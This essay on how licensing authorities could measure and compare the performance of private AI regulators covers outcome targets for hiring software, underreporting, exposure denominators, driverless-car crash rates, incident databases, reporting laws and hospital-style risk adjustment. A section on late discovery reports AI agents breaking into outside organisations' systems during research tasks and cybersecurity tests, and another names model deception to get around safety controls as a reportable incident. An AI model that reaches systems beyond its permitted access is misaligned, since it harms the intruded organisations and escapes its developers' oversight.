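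Massachusetts shows why a comparison group matters. The state required firms to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans, and reported that their use of these chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999. But toxic emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, including some without a similar programme.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used differences between states to deal with this problem. During the 1990s, 14 states required manufacturers to review their production processes and develop goals and procedures for reducing the risk from toxic chemicals. Bennear followed just over 31,000 plants across the country and found that those under the new requirements reduced their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. This design is much stronger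 than a before-and-after comparison, but states chose whether to adopt these laws, and the ones that did may have differed in other ways. The plants also reported their own releases to a federal inventory, and the weight of a chemical release is only a rough guide to the damage it does.

Bennear could evaluate a process standard only because plants were already recording outcomes. The National Academies note that safety rules meant mainly to prevent rare catastrophes are difficult to assess. If governments required AI developers to plan against biological attacks, they could not use attack rates to determine whether the planning helped, because such attacks are rare.

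### A complete outcome target

An outcome target for a private regulator needs to state the harm, the exposure, the threshold, the period, an attribution rule and the decision that follows a miss. A target for the hiring example might read as follows, with illustrative figures.

- Harm: a qualified woman whom the software rejects at the first screening, and who would have passed if women at that employer had passed at the same rate as men.
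- Exposure: every qualified woman whose application the software screened, at clients that screened at least 10,000 qualified women and 10,000 qualified men in the year.
- Threshold: at most 15 such rejections per 1,000 qualified women.
- Period: each calendar year, with quarterly reports to the licensing authority.
- Attribution rule: the private regulator answers for all screening from 90 days after a client signs its contract until the contract ends, except where it ordered the client to stop using the software and told the authority.
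- Decision after a miss: the private regulator may take no new clients until an outside examiner has found the cause and the authority has approved a correction. A second miss within three years ends the licence.

Nobody can identify which individual women the software wrongly rejected, so the authority has to estimate the number from the gap in pass rates. If client i screened wᵢ qualified women, and mᵢ and fᵢ are the pass rates for qualified men and women, the harm rate is

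Σ wᵢ · max(0, mᵢ − fᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ

For example, a private regulator might have two clients. The first screened 10,000 qualified women and passed 45% of them, compared with 50% of qualified men, which makes 500 excess rejections. The second screened 30,000 qualified women and passed 39%, compared with 40% of qualified men, which adds 300. The harm rate is 800 in 40,000, or 20 per 1,000, so the regulator misses its target. The formula counts a gap in women's favour as zero, so that a regulator can't offset bias against women at one client with bias against men at another. Bias against men would therefore need a separate target.

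The target has a minimum client size because even unbiased software produces gaps by chance. Suppose a private regulator's only client screens exactly the minimum of 10,000 qualified people of each sex and passes about half. Chance alone would push the gap over the threshold about one year in 60. If the minimum were 1,000, a client of that size would exceed the threshold by chance about one year in four, and the authority would regularly punish private regulators that had done nothing wrong. The higher minimum leaves applicants to smaller employers outside the target.

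Defining harm is a political choice. Hadfield and Clark mention nondiscrimination and demographic representation as two possible objectives for a private regulator in hiring, and the two can conflict. The model target pursues nondiscrimination by comparing qualified applicants. If the goal were representation, the authority would compare the people who passed with the wider population, and a private regulator could miss its target because few women had applied. Even "qualified" is contentious, since an employer that demanded ten years of uninterrupted work would exclude many mothers from the comparison.

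The threshold is political too, because it would allow up to 150 lost opportunities for every 10,000 qualified women. A government could base it on the harm it considers acceptable or on what the best software already achieves. When a private regulator misses its target, politicians also have to weigh the harm of closing a good regulator against that of keeping a bad one. Statisticians can work out the minimum client size for a given risk of false alarms, but somebody still has to decide how many false alarms to accept.

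### Arguments for each kind of standard

The usual argument for outcome standards is that firms can look for the cheapest way to meet them and change their methods as technology changes. This argument is strong in the case of AI because the technology changes so fast. One reply is that looking for methods costs money, and some small firms would rather have instructions. A private regulator could ease that burden by developing methods once and selling them to many clients. A second reply is that a firm has little reason to do better than the threshold. Measuring outcomes also costs the government money, and one workshop participant thought the government could end up "essentially running everything again".

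Prescriptive standards give firms certainty and are easy to inspect. Workshop participants suggested that they might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology works well. Catastrophic AI risk meets the first condition but probably not the second, since no safeguard has a long record of success against it. A prescriptive rule can also be what participants called a "fig leaf", because officials may not know how much safety it delivers. The argument for prescription is stronger for simple measures with a clear purpose, such as recording every decision that screening software makes, which the model target requires.

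The argument for management-based standards is that they use what firms know about their own hazards. Coglianese and Lazer recommend them where results are expensive to measure and firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one set of instructions. Catastrophic AI risk fits that description well. The main objection is that a firm may write a plan that minimises its costs and omits hazards an inspector is unlikely to notice. Inspectors therefore need considerable expertise. In 2002 officials at the Department of Agriculture's two largest inspection offices estimated that they might need up to five more years to review all the plans from plants in their areas. An AI licensing authority could leave private regulators to review the plans, but it would then need enough expertise to judge their reviews.

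Governments often combine the three. The Department of Agriculture set Salmonella limits alongside its planning requirements, and US rail rules require trains to have a crash-absorbing design and specify how much of an impact it must absorb. Some prescriptive rules contain equivalency clauses, which let a firm use another method if it proves that the method performs as well. For hiring software, a licensing authority could prescribe the records, require a programme for finding bias, and apply the outcome target wherever clients were large enough. Small employers would fall under the process standards alone, with an equivalency clause for any private regulator that could prove its own method was better.

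## Counting AI harms: detection, reporting and exposure

The model target for hiring software relies on the software recording every application and decision, so that an authority can work out the harm for itself. With most other AI harms, an authority depends on somebody noticing the harm and reporting it. The number of reports it receives is then

reported count = exposure × true harm rate × detection probability

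Detection probability is the chance that someone notices and reports a harm that occurred.

Suppose private regulators A and B each oversee clients whose products people use a million times a month. A's clients cause 20 harms a month, and A finds 80% of them, so it reports 16. B's clients cause 40, but B finds only 30% of them, so it reports 12. If the authority allowed at most 15 reported harms per million uses, B would meet the target and A would miss it, even though B's clients do twice as much harm.

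Counting reports also penalizes a regulator for getting better at detecting harm. If B hired more investigators and found 60% of harms, its count would rise from 12 to 24 even though its clients had caused no more harm. Similarly, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that Anthropic's counts of banned accounts, like the reports that online platforms file under European law, partly reflect how much the companies invest in finding abuse.

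The formula also doesn't account for duplicate and false reports, which push the count up. For example, several companies may report the same car crash, and a chatbot user may complain about something the chatbot did not cause.

An authority that doesn't know the detection probability can still calculate a range for the true rate of harm. If A finds between 50% and 90% of harms, its 16 reports imply a true rate of 18 to 32 per million. If B finds between 25% and 90%, its 12 reports imply 13 to 48 per million. The ranges overlap, so the authority cannot tell which regulator's clients are safer. The ranges widen when a larger share of harms might have gone unreported, as *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) shows for incident databases.

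### Choosing the denominator

Even with perfect detection, the ranking can depend on how the authority measures exposure. In this invented example, both regulators oversee chatbot companies and find every harm.

| | Regulator A's clients | Regulator B's clients |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in a year | 100 | 100 |
| Users | 10 million | 20 million |
| Queries | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Harms per million users | 10 | 5 |
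| Harms per billion queries | 50 | 100 |

B's clients look twice as safe per user and half as safe per query, because A's clients have fewer users who each ask far more questions. The better denominator depends on the harm. Emotional dependence develops in one person over many conversations, so an authority would probably count users. A chatbot can recommend a dangerous dose of medicine in a single answer, so queries are the better measure for that harm. The natural unit for software that screens loan or job applicants is the decision.

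Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are harder to fit into any of these measures. One instruction can start a task that lasts a few seconds or more than a day, and counting instructions would treat the two alike. Hours of agent activity would be a fairer measure, though an hour spent summarising documents carries less risk than an hour with access to a company's servers.

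Developers hold most exposure figures. An outsider can often find out how many miles a robotaxi company drives, but not how many queries a chatbot answers. Researchers sometimes use stand-ins for the missing figures. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) converts counts of AI incidents into rates, using California's records of autonomous miles for cars. For deepfakes, it uses the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that programmers have given to the main open-source tools, discounted for age. Stars measure programmers' interest, though, not how many fake images people make, and one person with one tool can produce thousands.

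A private regulator is better placed to get usage figures because it can require them in its contracts. A licensing authority could make reporting those figures a condition of the regulator's licence and check a sample against the clients' logs.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best-measured harm rates of any AI product. Miles are the accepted unit of exposure, the cars record their own collisions, and people have kept statistics on human drivers for decades. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It publishes the following comparison with human drivers in the same areas.

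| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study is older and covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo says it uses the same methods for the newer figures.

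Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion but found a smaller difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. The cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

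Both comparisons had to account for unequal detection. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires operators of automated cars to report even crashes with minor damage. Human drivers often don't call the police after a minor collision, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of their crashes that cause injury are never reported to police. A direct comparison of reported crashes would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are.

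Waymo corrected for this by raising the human injury rate. If it did so by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the uncorrected rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would still be 74%, down from 82%. IIHS instead removed minor crashes from the driverless cars' record. Its researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes reported by all operators and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a police report.

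Researchers have disagreed about several other parts of the benchmark:

- **Crashes or vehicles.** Police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed vehicles with the figure for crashes would make the fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to people, as it is.
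- **Where the cars drive.** Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because denser areas have more crashes. In San Francisco it reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, according to Collision Repair Mag. The two studies covered different outcomes and years as well as using different benchmarks, so the weighting explains only some of the gap at most.
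- **Which people.** The average human driver includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles also compared its cars with recent models that had modern driver-assistance systems. Claims for injuries were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for the newer cars, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports. Another possible comparison is with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo says that public data on such drivers cover too few kinds of crash.

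The insurance study is especially useful because its evidence comes from people who want compensation, and a car company can't stop them from filing claims.

A licensing authority would have trouble extending these methods to other companies. Waymo was the only operator whose mileage IIHS could obtain. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types in automated and human driving, which requires no mileage data and includes every company that reports. The comparison can show that a company has an unusually high share of crashes at junctions, but not whether the company crashes often. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, also warns that reading crash descriptions one by one will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

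Crash rates are also hard to compare when fleets are small. IIHS found that Waymo crashed 4% more often than human drivers in Austin, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so a single crash could change the conclusion. Even over its full 271 million miles, Waymo had only about three crashes with a serious injury.

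Reporting rules can also change while an authority is measuring progress. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect from 16 June 2025, no longer requires companies to report a crash involving a car with driver assistance, where a human is still driving, merely because the car needed towing. A count of reported crashes of this kind would have fallen that summer even if the roads were no safer. A target that spans a rule change therefore needs a baseline recalculated under the new definition.

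### Public databases of AI incidents

No other AI product has records this good. For chatbots, image generators and agents, the main public records are two collections of incidents that rely heavily on news reports. The AI Incident Database, run by volunteers and a non-profit, contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

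AI incident databases define incidents differently, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms. The OECD's monitor counts events in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and separately lists hazards that could plausibly have led to harm. A self-driving car that narrowly missed a pedestrian could therefore be an incident in the first database and a hazard in the second. The paper still argues that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most harms, because so many go unreported.

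Journalists' interests affect these counts. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that incident databases overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files reports with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. Both companies have many users and attract heavy press coverage, so their totals are weak evidence of how careful they are. Coverage also changes over time. Reporters may write more about AI as public interest grows, then ignore failures that have become routine.

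*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children and warned that dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems seldom produce an event that anyone can report. None of the incidents came from a child's own account. An authority that used these incidents to judge regulators of companion chatbots would mostly see acute cases that reached a court or a newspaper.

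Records of failures by AI agents have another bias. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects public disclosures, with the largest block coming from one independent research site, so companies with good disclosure programmes appear more often than secretive ones. The registry also gives an attack one record whether it had one victim or thousands. *The Agent Incident Registry* states that its counts do not measure how often agents fail or which vendor is riskier, so a licensing authority should not use them for either purpose.

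### What reporting laws add

Governments can require companies to report incidents that journalists would never hear about. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as having systemic risk, to report serious incidents. Under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, these reports would include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). These details would help an investigator decide whether a private regulator had missed a warning sign, but calculating a harm rate also requires figures on how much the AI is used.

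California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, has a narrower scope. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes three kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

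The National Law Review also lists as reportable any incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The theft of a model's weights would not have to be reported if it hurt no one. If the law works, reportable incidents will be too rare for their number to distinguish one private regulator from another.

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which must publish anonymised, combined information every year from 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). The public will therefore be unable to match an incident to a developer or its verifier. Members of the public can also submit confidential reports through Cal OES, which gives the state a source that doesn't depend on the developers.

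### Two cases of late discovery

In 2026 two leading developers found that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers weeks or months earlier. Both were searching their records because in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government website of Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used government emails to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, and staff saw the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence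 that the agent reached patient records.

According to the prime minister, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, 84 days passed between the break-in and the email. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI had not identified the incident. For the other 29, it knew and did not tell the agency. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period. SB 53's 15-day deadline would probably not have applied even in California, since nobody was hurt. At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised and said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

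Anthropic began its search on 23 July and within a day found three incidents, the oldest from April, in which its models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A set-up mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet. The two victims Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An authority that relied on victims' complaints would have missed those two incidents.

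The search covered 141,006 test runs but missed another group that also had internet access. Anthropic found that group in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It reported that it then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A regulator's count of incidents for the first quarter of 2026 would have been zero in April and July, and one by September.

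The incident rate in this case also depends heavily on the denominator. Three incidents in 141,006 runs are about 21 per million, while four in 481 million records are about 0.008 per million, a rate about 2,500 times lower. The larger set included many records of activity with no realistic chance of a break-in, so the smaller one is closer to real exposure. The numerator also needs a rule for what counts as one incident, because one of the three incidents consisted of four separate runs against the same company. Counting runs instead of incidents would double the first rate to about 43 per million.

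Statisticians can adjust for reporting delays if past reports follow a pattern. Suppose an authority usually learns of 40% of a quarter's harms by the end of the quarter. A count of 12 then suggests an eventual total of about 30. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses this kind of adjustment, called nowcasting, to estimate when incidents happened. But the method is based only on harms that somebody eventually found, and it cannot predict a sudden search of millions of old records.

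### How much goes unreported

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) summarises several studies that measured underreporting of road injuries by comparing police records with other sources. Police had no matching record for about two-thirds of road injuries in Queensland. In France, police recorded 37.7% of 59,714 casualties, and a later correction put the true national total at 3.4 times the police count. New Zealand police recorded fewer than two-thirds of the vehicle occupants admitted to hospital after crashes.

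These are visible injuries, in countries with well-organised police and hospitals. Harm from a chatbot is harder to recognise, so it may well be less likely to be detected. The New Zealand researchers also found that reporting varied with the victim's age, the severity of the injury and the length of the hospital stay. A single correction factor would therefore be unfair to a regulator whose clients mostly caused the kinds of harm that people tend to report.

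### Estimating the harms that nobody reported

An authority can estimate a regulator's detection probability by checking a random sample of the cases the regulator cleared as harmless. Suppose a regulator reviews its clients' chatbot conversations, reports 1,000 harms and clears the other 10 million conversations. The authority reads 10,000 of the cleared conversations, chosen at random, and finds three harms. This implies that the regulator missed about 3,000 harms, so its detection probability is about 25%.

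The estimate is rough because it depends on only three cases. The true number of missed harms could plausibly be from about 600 to 8,800, which would put detection between 10% and 62%. Reading 100,000 conversations would narrow the range considerably but cost ten times as much. Automated screening can reduce the work, though it can also miss harms. Anthropic used a simple scan to cut 481 million records to 9.2 million and then had an AI model read those. Sampling also raises privacy concerns, and it can't find harm that leaves no trace in the conversation, such as a user's later self-harm.

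Capture-recapture uses two independent lists instead. Biologists developed it to count animals, by marking some of them, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose a regulator's log contains 60 harms from a chatbot and hospital records contain 40, with 12 on both lists. The hospitals found 12 of the regulator's 60, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all harms, their 40 cases imply a total of 200:

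total = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different harms, so 112 of the estimated 200 are on neither. The regulator found 60 of the 200, or 30%. The small overlap between the lists also makes the estimate of 200 uncertain. A standard formula for small samples gives a total of about 191, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 120 to 265.

The method works only if appearing on one list does not make a harm more or less likely to appear on the other. If hospitals passed their cases to the regulator, the overlap might be 24, and the estimate would fall to 100. The regulator would then seem to find 60% of harms, although neither source had found any more. If the regulator mostly heard from adults and the hospitals mostly treated teenagers, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. Staff must also recognise the same case on both lists, which is difficult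 when users are anonymous. The estimate also leaves out harms that neither source could record, such as slowly growing dependence.

An authority can also raise detection directly by collecting reports from hospitals, insurers, researchers and the public, so that a regulator knows others may find what it misses. Penalties for concealment help too. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements. But if the state would discover a concealed incident one time in ten, the expected fine is at most $100,000, which is probably less than the cost of losing a licence or a large customer. Such penalties can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company that never searches has nothing to conceal and never triggers a deadline that starts at discovery. The law would need to require the search as well, for instance by making developers review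 a set share of their agents' records every month.

An authority can divide each regulator's reported rate by its estimated detection probability. With the figures from the first example, A's 16 reports become 20 harms per million uses and B's 12 become 40, so a ceiling of 30 would correctly pass A and fail B. The authority could also assume a low detection probability, say 20%, for any regulator that could not prove a higher one. A's 16 reports would then count as 80 harms per million, which would give A a strong reason to open its records to the authority's samplers. B could no longer gain by detecting fewer harms.

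## Comparing regulators whose clients carry different risks

After a licensing authority corrects its counts for unreported harm, it still has to account for some private regulators overseeing more dangerous products than others. In this invented example, regulator A's clients mostly sell chatbots that answer medical questions, which is a high-risk use, while regulator B's clients mostly sell low-risk writing assistants.

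| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | 8 million | 1 million |
| Low-risk uses | 2 million | 9 million |
| Harms | 369 | 114 |
| Harms per million uses | 36.9 | 11.4 |

A's clients cause about three times as many harms per use as B's, so under a ceiling of 20 harms per million uses, A would lose its licence and B would keep it. Yet A's clients cause fewer harms at each level of risk, with 45 per million high-risk uses and 4.5 per million low-risk uses, compared with 60 and 6 for B's clients. B has the lower overall rate only because nine-tenths of its clients' uses are low-risk. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

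### Observed and expected harms

Hospitals have the same difficulty, because those that take the sickest patients tend to have more deaths. A common solution is indirect standardisation, a form of risk adjustment. Analysts estimate how many deaths a hospital would have had if its patients had died at typical rates for people in their condition, and compare that figure with the actual number. For private AI regulators, the calculation would be

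expected harms = Σ (exposure in each risk class × reference rate for that class)

score = observed harms ÷ expected harms

If the reference rates are 50 harms per million high-risk uses and 5 per million low-risk uses, the expected total for A's clients is 8 × 50 + 2 × 5 = 410 harms, so A's score is 369 ÷ 410 = 0.9. The expected total for B's clients is 1 × 50 + 9 × 5 = 95, so B's score is 114 ÷ 95 = 1.2. A's clients caused 10% fewer harms than the reference rates predict, and B's caused 20% more.

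A regulator's score depends on where the reference rates come from. If the authority calculated them by pooling the two regulators' results, A would be compared mostly with itself, because it accounts for eight of every nine high-risk uses, and its score would rise from 0.9 to 0.96. Pooled rates also make the average regulator look acceptable by definition, even if every regulator is doing badly. A government that wants to set a limit on harm needs to fix the reference rates in advance, for example from the years before licensing began.

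Indirect standardisation can also be unfair when regulators' clients differ a lot. If A and B both had 40 harms per million high-risk uses and 10 per million low-risk uses, A would score 0.83 and B 1.37, because each score depends mostly on the class where that regulator does most of its business. Direct standardisation avoids this by applying every regulator's rates to the same mix of uses. With half the uses in each class, both regulators would have 25 harms per million. But this requires a reliable rate for every regulator in every class, which a regulator with few high-risk clients cannot provide.

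*Evaluating Risk-Adjusted Hospital Performance Using Large-Scale Data on Mortality Rates* compared direct standardisation with a weighted version of indirect standardisation across 124 hospitals. The results had correlations above 0.99, so the choice of method made little difference. Private regulators may specialise more than those hospitals did, so an authority should run both calculations where it has enough data.

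### Risk classes for AI

An authority could sort uses of AI by four features:

- **Capability:** what the model can do, such as whether it can find security flaws in software without expert help.
- **Domain:** the subject of the use, since a wrong answer about a drug dose is more dangerous than one about a film.
- **User population:** who uses the product, especially children and people in a mental health crisis.
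- **Autonomy:** whether the system only gives answers, acts after a person approves each step, or acts alone.

Dividing each feature into three levels would create 81 classes, many of them nearly empty. A class with 100,000 uses and a rate of 5 harms per million would produce an average of half a harm, far too few to estimate a reference rate. Hospital statisticians usually avoid this problem by fitting a model that predicts each patient's risk of death from characteristics such as age and diagnosis. The expected number of deaths is the sum of these predictions. An authority could do the same for AI uses, though it would need detailed records of harmful and harmless uses.

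Risk classes should reflect the danger that clients bring with them and exclude anything the regulator is supposed to change. If poor safeguards counted as a risk factor, a regulator that tolerated them would have a higher expected total and a better score. A system's autonomy is hard to classify because the regulator can change it. Suppose A orders a client to have a person approve the system's actions, and this moves a million uses from the high-risk class to the low-risk one and cuts their harm rate from 45 per million to 5. A has prevented 40 harms, but its expected total also falls, from 410 to 365, so its score stays at 0.9. If the authority fixed each product's class when the client signed its contract, A's score would improve to 0.8.

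### Chance and small numbers

Even an average regulator will rarely score exactly 1, because of chance. For hospitals, analysts often show how much chance variation to expect with a funnel plot, which plots each hospital's score against its size or expected number of deaths. Curved lines on either side of the target mark the range in which an average hospital would usually fall. The lines are far apart for small hospitals and close together for large ones, forming a funnel.

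Seaton and Manktelow (2012), in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, describe the usual pair of limits. An average hospital should fall within the 95% "alarm" limits 19 times in 20 and outside the 99.8% "action" limits only once in 500. When the expected number of harms is E, the approximate limits are

1 ± 1.96 ÷ √E (95%) and 1 ± 3.09 ÷ √E (99.8%)

Regulator A has 410 expected harms, which gives a 95% range of 0.903 to 1.097, so its score of 0.9 is just outside the range. Regulator B has 95 expected harms, which gives a range of 0.80 to 1.20, and its score is at the edge. Neither score is close to the 99.8% limits. An authority would have reason to look into B but not to revoke its licence on these figures alone.

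These formulas are unreliable when few harms are expected. Seaton and Manktelow calculated how often an average hospital would land above the upper 95% limit under three common methods of drawing the limits. This should happen 2.5% of the time, but with up to 50 expected deaths, the median was 1.2%, 2.0% or 3.0%, depending on the method. A licensing authority should therefore specify the method in the licence, before anyone knows which regulators will score near a limit.

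A more basic problem with small regulators is that real failures are hard to detect. If a regulator has 10 expected harms and its clients are truly 50% more dangerous than average, its count will exceed the upper 95% limit only about a quarter of the time. With 100 expected harms, the count would exceed the limit about 99% of the time. Frequent reviews increase false alarms. If an authority reviewed 10 average regulators every quarter, it would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one above the upper 95% limit within a year. Using the 99.8% limit would reduce that chance to 4%, but the authority would miss more bad regulators.

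Risk adjustment is never perfect, so hospitals' scores vary more than chance would predict, which analysts call overdispersion. If they ignore it, large hospitals fall outside the limits because of small differences that the adjustment missed. The statistician David Spiegelhalter addressed this in his work on funnel plots by using limits that stop narrowing once a hospital is large enough, as summarised in *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions* from REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. If an authority allowed for unexplained variation of about 10% between regulators, A's 95% range would widen to roughly 0.80 to 1.24, and its score of 0.9 would no longer fall outside it.

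Wider limits can also hide real differences. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* used Dutch data from 2013 to 2023 and found signs of systematic differences in mortality between intensive care units inside the limits. So an authority should not treat a score inside the limits as proof of good regulation.

Shrinkage deals with small numbers differently, by pulling each score towards the average, with the strongest pull on the scores that rest on the least evidence. If past data show that regulators' true scores usually differ by about 20%, a simple version is

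adjusted score = (observed harms + 25) ÷ (expected harms + 25)

A small regulator with 5 expected harms and 10 observed ones has a raw score of 2.0 but an adjusted score of 1.17, almost the same as B's 1.16. The adjustment is sensible for the small regulator because an average regulator of that size would have 10 or more harms about 3% of the time. But it also means that a small regulator that really is twice as dangerous will look only slightly worse than average until many more people have been hurt.

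Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, tested several of these methods on national heart-treatment data from England and Wales. Among 41 hospitals that performed heart surgery, the main methods flagged three outliers in total but agreed on only one. Among 88 hospitals that opened narrowed arteries without surgery, they flagged seven and agreed on two. The methods usually gave similar underlying probabilities, so most disagreements were about hospitals near a limit. The choice of method could still decide the outcome for a regulator near the limit whose licence depends on the result.

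Rankings are even less stable. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings* compared American data from two overlapping periods, 2014–2017 and 2015–2018. When researchers sorted 2,231 hospitals into ten groups by heart attack deaths, 73% changed groups between the two data sets. With three groups, 37% did. Only 2.3% changed status as statistical outliers, partly because most hospitals are never outliers. These results are a reason to use scores to identify regulators that may be failing, but not to reward the top-ranked regulator, which Freedman's description of certifiers that outperform one another would require.

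### What happened when governments scored hospitals

Risk adjustment involves many technical choices that can reverse a verdict on performance. Massachusetts gave four commercial vendors identical records of about 2.5 million hospital discharges and asked each to calculate how many deaths to expect. *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates* (Shahian, Wolf and colleagues, 2010) found that of the 28 hospitals with more deaths than expected in 2006 under one method, 12 had fewer than expected under at least one other. One method used 28% of the discharges, while another used 95%. The researchers advised the state against using any of the four methods. They could not say which vendor was right because, as one of them told Harvard Medical School, there was no objective measure of hospital quality to check the results against.

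Other comparisons have been more reassuring. *Observed to expected or logistic regression to identify hospitals* applied several statistical methods to the same Norwegian patients. The methods agreed on 48 of 51 hospitals for heart attacks, 50 of 51 for strokes and 44 of 45 for hip fractures. Deaths from specific conditions are easier to compare than all deaths in a hospital, but the contrast also suggests that the choice of formula matters less than which cases analysts include and how they measure risk. An authority could impose the same rules for both on every AI regulator. If each regulator brought its own risk model, as applicants in Connecticut may bring their own metrics, it could choose the one that made it look best.

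Hospitals and surgeons can also improve their scores by changing which patients they treat. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for patients' risk, in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared trends among older patients in these states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. Deaths among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. But bypass patients in the two states had also become healthier relative to those elsewhere, as measured by their hospital spending in the year before surgery, which fell by 4% to 5%.

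Dranove and colleagues therefore looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Doctors have little control over who has a heart attack, so hospitals could not improve this group's results by turning patients away. Healthier heart attack patients received more bypass operations, with little benefit. Among patients who had been in hospital the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points more than among healthier patients, on a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was weaker, as only one version of the analysis found a significant increase among sicker patients. Sicker patients did benefit in one way, as they became more likely to go to teaching hospitals. The study covers only the first few years of the scheme.

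Private AI regulators could improve their measured results by turning down riskier clients or charging them more. Within a class such as "mental health chatbots", some clients serve people in crisis while others offer breathing exercises, and a regulator will know more about the difference than the licensing authority does. The riskier clients, which most need a careful regulator, might then end up with the least careful one. A duty to accept clients would help, as would tracking harm across all products of a given kind, whichever regulator oversees them.

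A regulator could also make its risk-adjusted results look better by rating the same clients as riskier. Medicare, the American public health programme for older people, pays private insurance plans more for patients with more recorded illnesses. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that patients in these plans had risk scores about 14% higher in 2024 than similar patients in the traditional programme, because the plans recorded more diagnoses. Critics call this upcoding, though MedPAC attributes part of the difference to more complete records and part to fraud.

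The size of the effect is disputed. MedPAC projects that scores will be about 10% higher in 2026, and about 4% higher after a reduction required by law, at a cost of $22 billion. *MedPAC – with a grain of salt* (Buck, 2026), a memo from a group that defends the private plans, cites a government analysis that put the gap at 1.5% to 2%. MedPAC attributes most of this year's decline to a revised risk model and newer data, which suggests that redesigning the classes can reduce the problem. MedPAC also estimates that selection costs $57 billion, more than twice as much as coding, because patients who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join private plans.

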